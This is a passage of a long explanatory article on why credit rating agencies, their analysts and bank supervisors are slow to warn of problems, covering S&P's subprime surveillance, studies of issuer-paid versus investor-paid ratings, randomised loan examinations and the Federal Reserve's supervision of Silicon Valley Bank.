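Surveillance probably did not detect the problem sooner than the original assessors would have. The group rating new bonds had evidence in its model by July 2006, and surveillance had evidence in the payment data by September. Together, the two sets of evidence made a strong case for downgrades. According to D'Erchia, the new-ratings, surveillance and criteria staff worked together on the problem in early 2007, and the larger downgrades followed some months later. Raiter would say that a single group could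 have combined the evidence in 2006. He may be right, but that group would also have been earning fees from the banks whose bonds it was about to downgrade.

### Rules and examinations since

In July 2008 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on their examinations of Fitch, Moody's and S&P. They concluded that surveillance appeared to have been "less robust" than the initial ratings. Two of the three agencies had no written internal procedures for monitoring RMBS and CDOs.

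By then, S&P had begun to change its retesting policy. According to an internal email from October 2007, the agency would no longer exempt old ratings from new methods, and by 2010 it required a retest within a year of a model change. Moody's was slower to change. March 2008 notes from a Moody's credit committee record a decision to review only selected ratings after a change of method, because resources were limited.

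Since 2009 the SEC has required rating agencies to disclose whether they use different models for surveillance and for first ratings, and whether they also apply changes in their first-rating models to existing ratings. Agencies may still use separate models. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the SEC rules that followed also require agencies to have procedures for applying changes in their surveillance methods to current ratings within a reasonable time.

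The European Union's 2009 regulation on rating agencies is stricter about timing. It requires agencies to review their ratings at least once a year. An agency that changes a method has six months to review the affected ratings and must keep them under observation until the review is finished. If this rule had applied to S&P in July 2006, the agency would have had to finish reviewing its old subprime bonds by January 2007, six months before the mass downgrades. The regulation also limits how long a lead analyst may cover the same company, normally to four years, which addresses the familiarity that made company ratings too generous. Neither the American nor the European rules require a separate surveillance team.

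Two SEC enforcement cases from 2015 show that the older problems persisted. In January, the SEC found that S&P had changed an assumption in its RMBS surveillance between 2012 and 2014 without following its own process for changing criteria, and that the change made its ratings less conservative. In October, it penalised DBRS, a smaller agency that had told investors it analysed every RMBS rating each month and put it before a surveillance committee. From 2009 to 2011, DBRS had reviewed only some of the ratings because it lacked the staff and technology to review the rest.

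## Why rating changes come late

S&P was slow to downgrade subprime bonds for so many reasons that it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Ratings of companies and governments are easier to study. An agency monitors these borrowers for as long as it rates them, rival agencies usually rate the same ones, and anyone can look up the date of each downgrade. Most of the problems that analysts find through this monitoring arose after the first rating. But whatever makes an analyst slow to report new problems will probably make them slow to report old mistakes too.

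Rating agencies say they are slow on purpose because investors want stable ratings. Critics answer that the borrower usually pays for the rating and dislikes a downgrade. Outsiders see much the same delay under either explanation, so researchers have had to find cases where the two predict different things.

### Slow by design

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days earlier, Moody's still rated it A2, well inside investment grade, and had only just warned that the rating might change. Moody's cut the rating by ten notches on the day of the bankruptcy (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013, *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*).

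Agencies say they rate "through the cycle", meaning that a rating reflects a borrower's long-term ability to pay rather than ups and downs that should pass. *The price impact of rating announcements* (Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge, 2005), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, describes three kinds of event that typically leave a rating unchanged: those whose effect is temporary, such as an economic slowdown; uncertain, such as a merger that has not happened yet; or reversible, such as a fall in profit margins.

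They then read a random sample of 30 downgrades from 2001 to 2004. Only three (10 per cent) mentioned new developments. The other 27 cited long-term financial trends or information that was already public. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent, but even at 27 per cent, most downgrades would have mentioned no new developments. Weinstein's 1977 study, which they cite, similarly found that at least 65 of 100 rating changes by Moody's responded to public information.

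Agencies know this is slow, and in the 1980s they added two faster signals. An outlook gives the likely direction of a rating, usually over the next two years. A watch list, such as S&P's CreditWatch, is a stronger signal, and the agency normally decides on the rating within 90 days. Of 30 negative watch listings that Micu and colleagues sampled, 60 per cent referred to a recent announcement by the company.

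The insurance broker Aon shows how outlooks, watch lists and rating changes work together. S&P gave Aon a negative outlook in August 2003, after an earnings report showed that its profit margins were below its competitors'. Fourteen months later, when regulators announced an investigation into Aon's business practices, S&P downgraded it and also put it on the watch list for a possible second downgrade. Aon settled with the regulators in March 2005, and S&P left the rating unchanged. Measuring S&P's speed by the downgrade alone would miss that it had publicly identified a problem more than a year earlier.

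Investors pay attention to the faster signals. Micu and colleagues found that share prices and the price of insurance against default moved after all three kinds of announcement, and that the insurance price reacted most to watch listings for a downgrade. But markets mostly move before ratings change. Micu and colleagues cite an estimate by Covitz and Harrison that about 75 per cent of the change in bond spreads came in the six months before a downgrade.

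### Why anyone wants a slow rating

A rating change can force people to act. Some loan contracts let lenders demand immediate repayment after a downgrade, and many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. If an agency downgrades a company in March and restores its rating in June, a fund may have had to sell its bonds at a low price and buy them back at a higher one. Moody's describes such reversals as particularly damaging to investors.

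Moody's shareholders evidently thought rating reversals were bad for business. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, studied the company's share price over 12 years and found that it fell by an average of 0.41 per cent on days when Moody's reversed a rating change made in the previous three months. There were 90 such days, and the losses add up to 31 per cent of the company's market value.

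Moody's share price did not consistently fall when a borrower defaulted within six months of holding an investment-grade rating, which is about as late as a warning can be. Only 42 days had such a default, so an effect would have been harder to detect. Still, an executive watching the share price would have learned to worry more about changing a rating twice than about changing it too late.

Löffler offers two explanations. The market may exaggerate how much a reversal reveals about the quality of ratings. Or issuers, fund managers and agencies may all be comfortable with generous, stable ratings, because they let a manager buy higher-yielding bonds and still comply with the rules. But according to *A Point in Time Perspective on Through the Cycle Ratings*, several US surveys found that most investors thought the agencies too slow. Both this finding and Löffler's second explanation are plausible,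 because a manager who has to sell after a downgrade and an analyst who wants to know which companies are in trouble need different things from a rating.

### Agencies that investors pay

A few smaller agencies charge investors instead of borrowers. In *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) use a theoretical model to argue that investors who trade on ratings will pay most for ratings that are as informative as possible about the company, while an agency that companies pay has reason to design its ratings differently. If so, investor-paid agencies should also report bad news sooner.

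Research on the years up to mid-2002 found that downgrades by Egan-Jones, the best-known investor-paid agency, helped to predict later downgrades by the big agencies, but not the reverse. Berwart and colleagues extended the comparison to the end of 2007 and found an effect in both directions. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by Fitch, Moody's or S&P more likely for up to six months, and a downgrade by one of those three made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four. These figures measure how long the effect lasted, not an average head start. Egan-Jones still led on upgrades.

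Two findings help to separate the effect of policy from that of incentives. When Berwart and colleagues counted outlooks and watch listings as well as rating changes, the big agencies' influence on Egan-Jones's downgrades lasted four to five months instead of four. The big agencies were less cautious with outlooks than with ratings, which we would expect if part of the delay came from a policy of keeping ratings stable. But the gap between them and Egan-Jones had also narrowed after the Enron and WorldCom bankruptcies, when Congress and the SEC were threatening the big agencies with tighter rules. Since they could speed up under political pressure, their own policy had probably allowed them to act faster before. A later version of the paper (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2019) added data from after December 2007, when Egan-Jones gained the same official status as the big agencies, and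 found that some of the differences had continued to fade.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify the risk of default, and they still lagged after an adjustment for Moody's preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers more accurately by risk. So the preference for stability doesn't explain the whole delay. The rest may reflect differences in the agencies' methods as well as in who pays them.

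The newest comparison, Qin and Zhou's (2025) *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, is less favourable to investor-paid ratings. It found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were more accurate overall. Compared with Egan-Jones, S&P was stricter and more accurate, while Fitch was less strict and at best about as accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was also more likely to reverse itself. Some of its lead in timing may therefore have come from accepting more false alarms, which any monitor could choose to do.

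### When a downgrade costs the client money

A comparison between agencies can mislead if they differ in some other way. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, avoided this problem by comparing how the same agencies treated different borrowers. They used loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. In 2005, for example, Walt Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion this way. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a downgrade of one more notch would have raised its interest rate by 0.01 percentage points, or up to $225,000 a year.

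The agencies instruct analysts in their guidelines to ignore the effect of a rating on the borrower. But Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 loans to 510 companies and found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when the downgrade would cost it more. On average, an agency had a 2.57 per cent chance of downgrading a company in any quarter. Where the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of about 26 per cent. Downgrades that did come were about 155 days later.

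Agencies were more reluctant to downgrade more profitable clients, and borrowers whose interest rate depended on the agency's own rating. The reluctance was absent for loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios, which meant a downgrade would not change the rate. Borrowers with more to lose might also have been better at hiding bad news. To test this, Herpfer and Maturana looked at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices collapsed in 2014, when their trouble was obvious. The effect was even larger for these companies.

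The result also held within a single loan, as the borrower moved from a rating where the next downgrade would cost it nothing to one where it would cost a lot. This matters because companies do not choose their loans at random. A general policy of keeping ratings stable cannot easily explain the result, because such a policy applies equally at every rating. This is therefore the best evidence here that incentives delay warnings. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their promises of impartiality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies then treated these borrowers differently.

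### Which analysts get promoted

An analyst doesn't personally lose the fee when a client leaves, so the agency's interest in keeping clients has to influence analysts in some other way. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues (2018) looked for that influence in analysts' careers at Moody's. They used more than 40,000 reports published between 2002 and 2011 to work out when 177 corporate debt analysts were promoted or left.

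Each analyst received a yearly accuracy score from 0 to 2. They earned one point if share prices reacted more strongly than usual to their ratings, and another if S&P often moved its own ratings towards theirs. A second score, also from 0 to 2, measured pessimism. Analysts earned one point for downgrading a sizeable share of their companies in a year when S&P did not, and another if their ratings were mostly lower than a statistical model predicted. The table shows the share of analysts at the extremes of both scores who were promoted the following year.

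| | Pessimism 0 | Pessimism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0 | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy 2 | 36.1% | 9.6% |

Moody's rewarded accuracy, but the most accurate analysts were nearly four times as likely to be promoted if they were not also pessimistic. Accurate pessimists were promoted slightly less often than colleagues who were neither accurate nor pessimistic. Some of these groups are small, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which also appeared in the full statistical analysis. Optimists gained no clear advantage.

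The two scores also conflict over time. An analyst who downgrades a company a year before S&P can look pessimistic immediately, but gets credit for leading only when S&P follows. An ambitious analyst would therefore do better to make the correct call at about the same time as everyone else.

Downgrades that surprised the market were also risky for the analyst. If a downgrade came with one of the sharpest falls in a company's share price, about 10 per cent or more after adjusting for market movements, the analyst's odds of a better career outcome the next year were 36 to 53 per cent lower. These downgrades are arguably the most useful, because investors had not expected them. Kisgen and colleagues suggest that Moody's preferred its analysts to release bad news gradually.

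When Moody's downgraded a company and S&P did not, the odds that the company had a new Moody's analyst the following year were 52 per cent higher. Analysts leaving the firm did not fully explain this. Some new analysts therefore inherit companies that are already in decline, which complicates the earlier finding that new analysts downgrade more. Kisgen and colleagues found no evidence that the new analysts were less pessimistic in the following year, but the old analysts had still lost a client, and their colleagues could see it.

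These findings may have more innocent explanations. A downgrade can damage a company, so Moody's might reasonably want analysts who don't downgrade lightly. It may also promote people for charm or clear writing, which Kisgen and colleagues could not measure. Other agencies may behave differently. Moody's seems to have put less weight on accuracy in its promotions after the SEC began annual examinations of rating agencies in 2007, so outside inspection did not obviously help. The examiners were checking whether agencies followed their own stated methods, not whether the ratings were right.

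### The price of going first

Most governments pay for their ratings, so they are clients too. *First-mover disadvantage* (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2022) studied 55 episodes between 2000 and 2019 in which Fitch, Moody's and S&P all downgraded the same country within five years of one another. S&P moved first in 62 per cent of them. When Moody's was not first, it typically downgraded 313 days after the first agency.

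Governments can cancel their rating contracts, as Turkey did in 2013 after a series of downgrades, so D'Erchia's point that nobody can shop around for surveillance does not hold for them. When a government cancels, the agency loses the fee and may also lose the business of state-owned companies there. If investors still want the rating, the agency may have to keep monitoring the country without pay. Klusak and colleagues estimate that a downgrade by S&P raised the chance of a cancelled contract three years later by 2.4 percentage points. The increase was 3.3 points for countries with less than $100 billion of debt, with no clear effect for larger borrowers.

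These findings are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Klusak and colleagues also tested whether S&P suffered an additional penalty when it was the first agency to downgrade, and found no significant effect. Their evidence suggests only that S&P, which is usually the first to downgrade, lost some contracts because of its downgrades. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because S&P announced 14 of the 22 lost contracts in their data on a single day in February 2011. Those 14 included contracts with Germany and Switzerland, which both had the top rating, so a downgrade can hardly have caused those two cancellations.

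Still, the paper's reasoning is sound. If one agency downgrades a country in January and another follows in November, the government directs most of its anger at the first, because by November the bad news is old. The early warning helps investors everywhere, most of whom pay the agency nothing. An agency that the borrower pays therefore takes the risk of warning early by itself, while everyone shares the benefit, including its rivals, who can now downgrade the country more safely.

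Downgrades can also hurt individual analysts. In 2012, sovereign analysts from S&P and Fitch faced prosecution in Italy for market manipulation after both agencies downgraded the country. The court acquitted them all, but the process took five years.

### How rewards set the date of a warning

In a made-up example, a monitor follows 100 companies whose profits have just slumped. The slump is lasting at 20 of them and temporary at the other 80, but the monitor cannot tell which is which. Every three months, half of the remaining temporary slumps end. Waiting therefore reduces false alarms but leaves investors in the 20 companies with lasting slumps unwarned for longer.

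Suppose the monitor loses 4 points of reputation for each quarter it delays a warning about a bad company and 3 points for each false alarm. If it waits six months, 20 temporary slumps have not yet ended, so it issues 20 false alarms and loses 60 points. It also issues 20 correct warnings, each two quarters late, and loses another 160 points, for a total of 220. The fourth column of the table shows the total for other dates.

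Only the rewards change in the next cases. In the fifth column, the monitor loses 6 points for a false alarm because investors and managers dislike reversals. In the last column, it also loses 3 points for every warning, true or false, that it issues before a rival agency does. The rival warns after 12 months, and from then on nobody blames the monitor for warning too.

| Monitor waits | False alarms | Quarters late, all bad companies | Cost: false alarm 3 | Cost: false alarm 6 | Cost: false alarm 6, going first 3 |
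|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80 | 0 | 240 | 480 | 780 |
| 3 months | 40 | 20 | **200** | 320 | 500 |
| 6 months | 20 | 40 | 220 | **280** | 400 |
| 9 months | 10 | 60 | 270 | 300 | 390 |
| 12 months | 5 | 80 | 335 | 350 | **350** |

The date that minimizes the monitor's total penalty moves from three months to six, and then to twelve, although its evidence and skill stay the same. Doubling the penalty for a false alarm adds three months, which is the effect of a stability policy. Penalizing the monitor for acting before its rival adds six more, even though that penalty is smaller than the one for a single quarter's delay on one bad company. The effect is so large because the monitor can avoid this penalty completely by letting the rival go first.

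Even with the mildest penalty, the best date produces 40 false alarms and 20 true ones. A monitor that warns early enough to be useful will often be wrong, and an employer who counts only its mistakes will conclude that it is bad at the job. Egan-Jones's more frequent reversals therefore seem less damning.

The example also suggests why someone eventually goes first. If the monitor expected the rival to take 15 months, waiting that long would be too harmful, and the monitor would do best to warn alone after nine months. S&P may have led on government downgrades partly because it could not count on Moody's or Fitch to move soon.

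### A separate team with the same paymaster

Handing the 100 companies to a separate surveillance team would remove the embarrassment of admitting that one's own rating was too high, a deterrent the table leaves out. The costs in the last column would remain, because the client's fee would still go to the same agency and the same executives would still decide promotions. A separate team facing those costs would also wait 12 months. It might even have less to gain from speaking up, if the original analysts share the credit for good ratings but surveillance is known only for upsetting clients.

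Separation can do more about delay that comes from policy. One group could keep ratings stable while another issued quick warnings that don't commit anyone to a downgrade. Outlooks and watch lists already work roughly like this, and an agency could let a surveillance team use them without asking the people who manage the rating. But the team would have to be willing to use them, since Moody's had a watch list in 2008 and put Lehman on it only five days before the bankruptcy.

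When incentives delay warnings, an agency has to change the consequences for the analysts who give them. It could wait a year or two before judging a downgrade, then credit the analyst if the borrower's condition did worsen, even if the borrower had taken its business elsewhere. Moody's partly did this by rewarding accuracy, but its treatment of pessimists undermined those rewards. Charging investors instead of borrowers removes the fear of losing the borrower's business, though funds that already own a bond may want a downgrade no more than its issuer does.

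In banks, loan review reports directly to the board, which partly solves this problem because directors have less reason than lenders to protect a particular borrower or a loan officer's record. But directors are still responsible for the bank's profits, and downgrading a loan can reduce those profits no matter who finds the weakness.

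## Whether bank supervisors catch what banks miss

Government bank examiners don't lose a client when they lower a rating, and they don't share in the bank's profits. If monitors warn late mainly because of money, examiners should warn sooner than rating agencies or a bank's own staff. In the United States, examiners re-rate a large sample of company loans every year. For several years they chose many of those loans at random, which allows a cleaner test of monitoring than credit ratings do. They did much worse at supervising whole banks in 2022.

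### How examiners re-rate a loan

A company that needs a very large loan often borrows from several banks at once, through a lead bank that arranges the deal. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly check a sample of these loans each year in the Shared National Credit Program. Between 2007 and 2015 the program covered loans of more than $20 million held by at least three supervised institutions.

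Ivanov and Wang (2019), in *The Impact of Bank Supervision on Corporate Credit*, describe how supervisors rate banks' loans. Banks send in their loan data in February, and the agencies choose which loans to examine in March. Two examiners, typically from different agencies, each rate a loan as pass, special mention, substandard, doubtful or loss, and a third settles any disagreement. The bank must then set aside 20 per cent of the money drawn on a substandard loan, 50 per cent on a doubtful one and all of it on a loss. Banks appeal against fewer than one in 400 ratings and win about a fifth of those appeals.

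Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, used the program's confidential records to ask whether banks rate their loans too generously. They numbered the ratings from 1 (pass) to 5 (loss) and followed them from 1994 to 2021. The average loan's rating worsened by 0.069 of a grade per year.

Gaul and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that ratings start too high. In their model, a loan has a fixed chance each year of moving from one rating to any other. Over time the loans settle into a stable mix of ratings, in which upgrades and downgrades cancel out. If the average rating keeps getting worse, the mix must have started better than the stable one, and they call the difference inflation.

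Banks are not supposed to make loans that deserve less than a pass rating, so nearly every new loan starts at the top of the scale and its rating can only fall. Even honest ratings would fall as some sound borrowers ran into trouble. The decline in ratings therefore includes both failures that the bank missed and failures that arose later.

Gaul and colleagues have better evidence that banks knew more than their ratings showed. Ratings on the fifth of loans with the highest interest margins fell by 0.085 of a grade per year more than ratings on the fifth with the lowest, so banks had charged for a risk that their ratings left out. This isn't conclusive, because "pass" covers a wide range of borrowers and the riskier ones will deteriorate more often. Ratings also fell faster on fully drawn loans (about 0.11 of a grade per year) than on undrawn ones (0.015). A downgrade costs the bank more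 when the borrower has drawn the money, which gives the bank a reason to set the initial rating too high. But companies in trouble also tend to draw whatever credit they have left.

### What random selection adds

The examinations offer a better test, because chance decided which loans many of the examiners read. The design worked like this:

1. Each bank submitted its current rating of every loan before it knew which ones examiners would read.
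2. The agencies picked some loans deliberately, for instance in industries that were growing fast or doing badly. They drew others at random, at rates that depended on the loan's size, its previous rating and the type of lender.
3. Examiners read the selected loans and set their final ratings for the year. Every other loan kept the rating its bank had submitted.
4. Gaul and colleagues compared examined and unexamined loans from the same lead bank, year and sampling group. They also ran the comparison with an allowance for the loans that the agencies had picked deliberately.

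The data contain 34,113 yearly observations of loans, and examiners had reviewed the loan in about 30 per cent of them. The table shows the average change in rating, where a positive number means a worse rating.

| Period | Unexamined loans | Extra change for examined loans |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's final rating to the bank's new submission | 0.110 | −0.001 |
| The bank's submission to this year's final rating | 0.000 | 0.047 |
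| Whole year | 0.110 | 0.046 |

The top row is a check on the design. Before the examination, banks had treated the two groups of loans alike, as we would expect if selection was close to random. Ivanov and Wang report that lead banks see the list of selected loans and update their data before examiners start work. Banks could have used that time to change the ratings of the selected loans, but the submitted ratings show no sign of this.

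The middle row shows the examiners' own contribution. They lowered ratings by a net total of almost five grades for every 100 loans they read. Over the whole year, ratings of examined loans fell about 42 per cent further than those of unexamined loans, so an examination brought forward about five months of the usual decline in ratings. Gaul and colleagues describe this as a gain in timeliness.

That is a real but modest gain. Nobody knows how many overrated loans the examiners read and passed, so the share they caught can't be calculated. The comparison is also between the examiner's opinion and the bank's latest one, so it can't separate a poor original decision from slow monitoring since then. Gaul and colleagues did not check whether the loans that examiners marked down later defaulted more often than the rest.

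The banks' next ratings are weak evidence of whether the supervisors or the banks were right. Across all examined loans, the correction had not measurably faded by then. But loans that supervisors had downgraded then improved by about a third of a grade relative to other loans. Some of those borrowers may have recovered, or their banks may have quietly reversed part of a downgrade they disagreed with.

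Examiners lowered the ratings of loans deliberately selected for required review by about 0.10 of a grade on average, compared with 0.04 for loans drawn at random. An agency that wants the most corrections per hour should therefore review the loans where it expects problems. But the random draws also turned up faults, and examiners who reviewed only those suspect loans would never learn how many faults they were missing elsewhere.

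### Loans that nobody examined

Examinations also seem to have changed the ratings of loans that examiners did not examine. Where examiners read an extra 10 per cent of a bank's lending, the bank rated its unexamined loans about 0.07 of a grade lower in its next submission. This effect is larger than the direct effect on an examined loan, and there are more than twice as many unexamined loans. If the estimate is right, most of the program's benefit comes from the unexamined loans.

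This result is less certain than the direct effect because the share of a bank's lending that examiners reviewed was not purely random. The agencies looked harder where they expected problems, and the unexamined loans at those banks may have been getting worse anyway.

Gaul and colleagues believe that banks learned about an industry from the examiners and applied it to similar loans. They argue that banks were probably not just reacting to punishment, because the share of loans downgraded, as opposed to the share read, did not predict later changes. However, their estimate for downgrades is too imprecise to rule that out. Alternatively, a bank that has had much of its lending read may expect the examiners to return and prefer to report bad news first, as the Argentine loan officers did when a successor was due.

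### What banks do after a bad rating

Loans with bad ratings are usually worse loans, so a bank might cut its lending to those borrowers whatever the examiners thought. To separate the effect of the rating from the state of the borrower, Ivanov and Wang used the differences in strictness between examiners. For each loan, they measured how leniently the first examiner assigned to it had voted on other loans that year, compared with colleagues in the same district. An examiner who was one standard deviation more lenient lowered the chance of a rating below "pass" by about 11 percentage points, so some borderline loans got a bad rating only because of which examiner reviewed them.

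Within a year of a bad rating from examiners, banks cut the borrower's credit line by about 12 per cent compared with similar loans. Term loans, which are harder to renegotiate, did not shrink. Lead banks were also 16 per cent more likely to monitor the loan actively and 83 per cent more likely to lower their own rating of it, although no rule required them to match the examiners' rating.

Examiners have a kind of influence that S&P's surveillance group lacked, but it can harm borrowers. Because luck decided these ratings, the borrowers who lost credit were no riskier than those who kept it, and Ivanov and Wang found that a bad rating had no effect on late payments or breaches of loan terms. Small companies suffered most, with their total credit falling by about 23 percentage points because they could not replace bank loans with money from other investors. These results show that banks act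 on what examiners tell them, but they don't show whether examiners are usually right.

### Interest rate risk in 2022

Examiners also rate whole banks, and in 2022 the main danger to banks was easy to understand. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5 per cent interest, and new bonds soon pay 4 per cent. The old bond is then worth about $80. The bank will still get its $100 back if it holds the bond for ten years, but it can do that only if depositors leave enough of their money in the bank. US deposit insurance generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so anyone with much more than that has good reason to withdraw money at the first sign of trouble.

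Accounting rules made the losses less visible. A bank that says it will hold a bond to maturity can value the bond at roughly the purchase price and disclose the loss in a footnote. If the bank classes the bond as available for sale, the loss appears on the balance sheet.

*How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Gopalan and Granja, 2024) studies the confidential CAMELS ratings that US supervisors give banks. The ratings are named after the six things they cover: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk, including interest rate risk.

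Before the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, supervisors lowered the sensitivity rating of about 6 per cent of the banks they examined, regardless of how exposed the banks were to rate rises. Afterwards, they lowered it for about 16 per cent of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8 per cent of the least exposed fifth. They were also less likely to downgrade banks that made heavy use of derivatives, which can protect against rate rises, so they evidently understood the risk.

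But supervisors were late to downgrade exposed banks. Bond prices fell before the Federal Reserve raised rates, because investors expected the increases, and most banks had already disclosed large losses by the time downgrades picked up in the second quarter of 2022. The examination timetable does not explain the delay, since supervisors examined many exposed banks in the preceding months and did not downgrade them more than others. They seem to have waited for rates to rise instead of assessing beforehand how a rise would affect banks.

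Gopalan and Granja found no sign that supervisors were more likely to downgrade banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, though some of their estimates are imprecise. Supervisors also did not significantly mark banks down for losses on bonds held to maturity until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Until then, supervisors had apparently accepted the banks' assurance that they could hold the bonds to maturity.

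State and federal supervisors behaved alike, even though earlier research had found federal ones stricter. The country had several sets of examiners, all independent of the banks, but they largely agreed on which losses mattered. Another agency with the same outlook would not have helped much.

Even the downgrades that supervisors did issue had little effect. *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Granja and Gopalan, 2025) estimates that a downgraded bank reduced the share of its securities with long maturities by about one percentage point, from an average of 21.5 per cent. According to the paper, if supervisors had applied their mid-2022 standards two quarters earlier, losses at US banks would have been $9.44 billion smaller by the end of the year, which is only about 1 per cent of the core capital of the banks concerned. Many of the downgrades came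 near the end of the period studied, so banks may have adjusted more later.

### Silicon Valley Bank's two supervisory teams

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors and put much of the money into long-term securities. Most of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit. The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion within a few years. On 8 March 2023 it announced a plan to restructure its balance sheet. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money the next day, and the bank failed on 10 March.

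Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. In the cover letter, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". The review is especially useful here because one Federal Reserve team had handed supervision of SVB to another in 2021, when the bank outgrew the $100 billion limit for regional banks.

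The regional team had rated SVB satisfactory overall every year from 2017, and its liquidity strong. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, one examiner typically covered liquidity, interest rate risk and the investment portfolio. The large-bank team took over in July 2021 and began examining liquidity in August with a wider group of specialists. By 2 November it had sent the bank six findings, two of which required immediate attention. Many of the problems were breaches of guidance that applies to banks of every size, so the regional team had missed them, and they were not just the result of stricter rules for large banks.

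Within four months, new supervisors had found basic faults in an area that their predecessors had rated strong. Supporters of a second team hope for this kind of result.

That autumn the new team considered rating SVB's governance deficient, but it and its superiors decided that they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. They postponed the rating and carried out another examination. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that one reason was a reluctance to overturn a recent rating. The earlier rating therefore influenced the new team even though a different team had given it.

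| | Governance | Liquidity | Interest rate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners see a problem | From 2018 | Autumn 2021 | 2020 |
| Main formal findings | 31 May 2022 | 2 November 2021 | 15 November 2022 |
| Downgrade | 17 August 2022, to "less than satisfactory" | 17 August 2022, from "strong" to "satisfactory" | Planned on 1 November 2022, never issued |
| Enforcement agreement | In draft when SVB failed | In draft when SVB failed | Not part of the original plan |

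Supervisors were slowest to act on interest rate risk. SVB had breached its own long-term limits on this risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Examiners could see breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and in 2020 one examiner proposed a mild warning about the bank's failure to deal with them. In June 2022 an internal report listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. SVB was bigger than any bank ranked above it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The large-bank team had meanwhile put off a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first.

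In April 2022, SVB changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. This made the risk look smaller and brought the figures closer to the bank's limits, but didn't reduce the risk itself. SVB had discussed the change with supervisors in January, and they recorded no concerns.

On 11 October 2022 supervisors still considered SVB's sensitivity to market risk satisfactory. SVB then told them that its income was about to fall, although its model had predicted a rise, and on 1 November they decided on a downgrade. Two weeks later they wrote to the chief executive about the faulty model. But in that letter, published as the Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), they postponed the ratings until early 2023 so that two sets could be issued together. SVB failed 129 days after supervisors decided on the downgrade.

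The enforcement agreement moved just as slowly. In August 2022 supervisors told SVB that they would start on it "shortly", in a letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) later released. The agreement was to be informal and confidential, and would hold the board and managers to account. Offices in San Francisco and Washington had to approve the text, as did California's state regulator, and some of the people involved wanted to see whether coming examinations would add to it. The agreement was still a draft 205 days after the letter.

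### Pressure from above or misplaced attention

These supervisors had no revenue to protect, but staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure from their superiors to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The bank's healthy profits also reassured them. Resources were tight too, because the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

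Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners already had considerable powers but behaved too much like management consultants, and needed to concentrate on the core financial risks. The 31 findings still open when SVB failed give this some support, since roughly a dozen concerned technology and data security, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest rate risk. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also concluded that examiners should have looked more closely at the risk from rising rates.

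Each explanation probably accounts for different faults. Misplaced attention explains why nobody examined interest rate risk properly, but not the delay over governance and liquidity problems, which supervisors had already found and documented.

A quicker downgrade also might not have saved the bank. A downgrade in November 2021 would have come before the first rate rise, when SVB could have sold bonds at a smaller loss. But banks on average changed little after a downgrade, and SVB tended to adjust its models instead of its balance sheet. When its liquidity tests showed a large shortfall in 2022, it changed two assumptions, which cut the amount it needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors would probably have had to restrict what the bank could do, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its review that they could have recommended such limits in May 2022.

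### Why loans were easier than banks

The loan examiners succeeded with less information than SVB's supervisors had. They relied mainly on documents from the lead bank, while SVB's supervisors met regularly with its managers and saw its internal stress tests.

The bigger difference was in what happened by default. A loan examination starts in May and lasts six to eight weeks. Two or three votes settle the rating without a wider consensus, and the bank then has to set money aside. A new rating for SVB needed the agreement of both the San Francisco Fed and staff in Washington, so anyone's doubts could delay it, and the old "satisfactory" rating stayed in place during the discussions.

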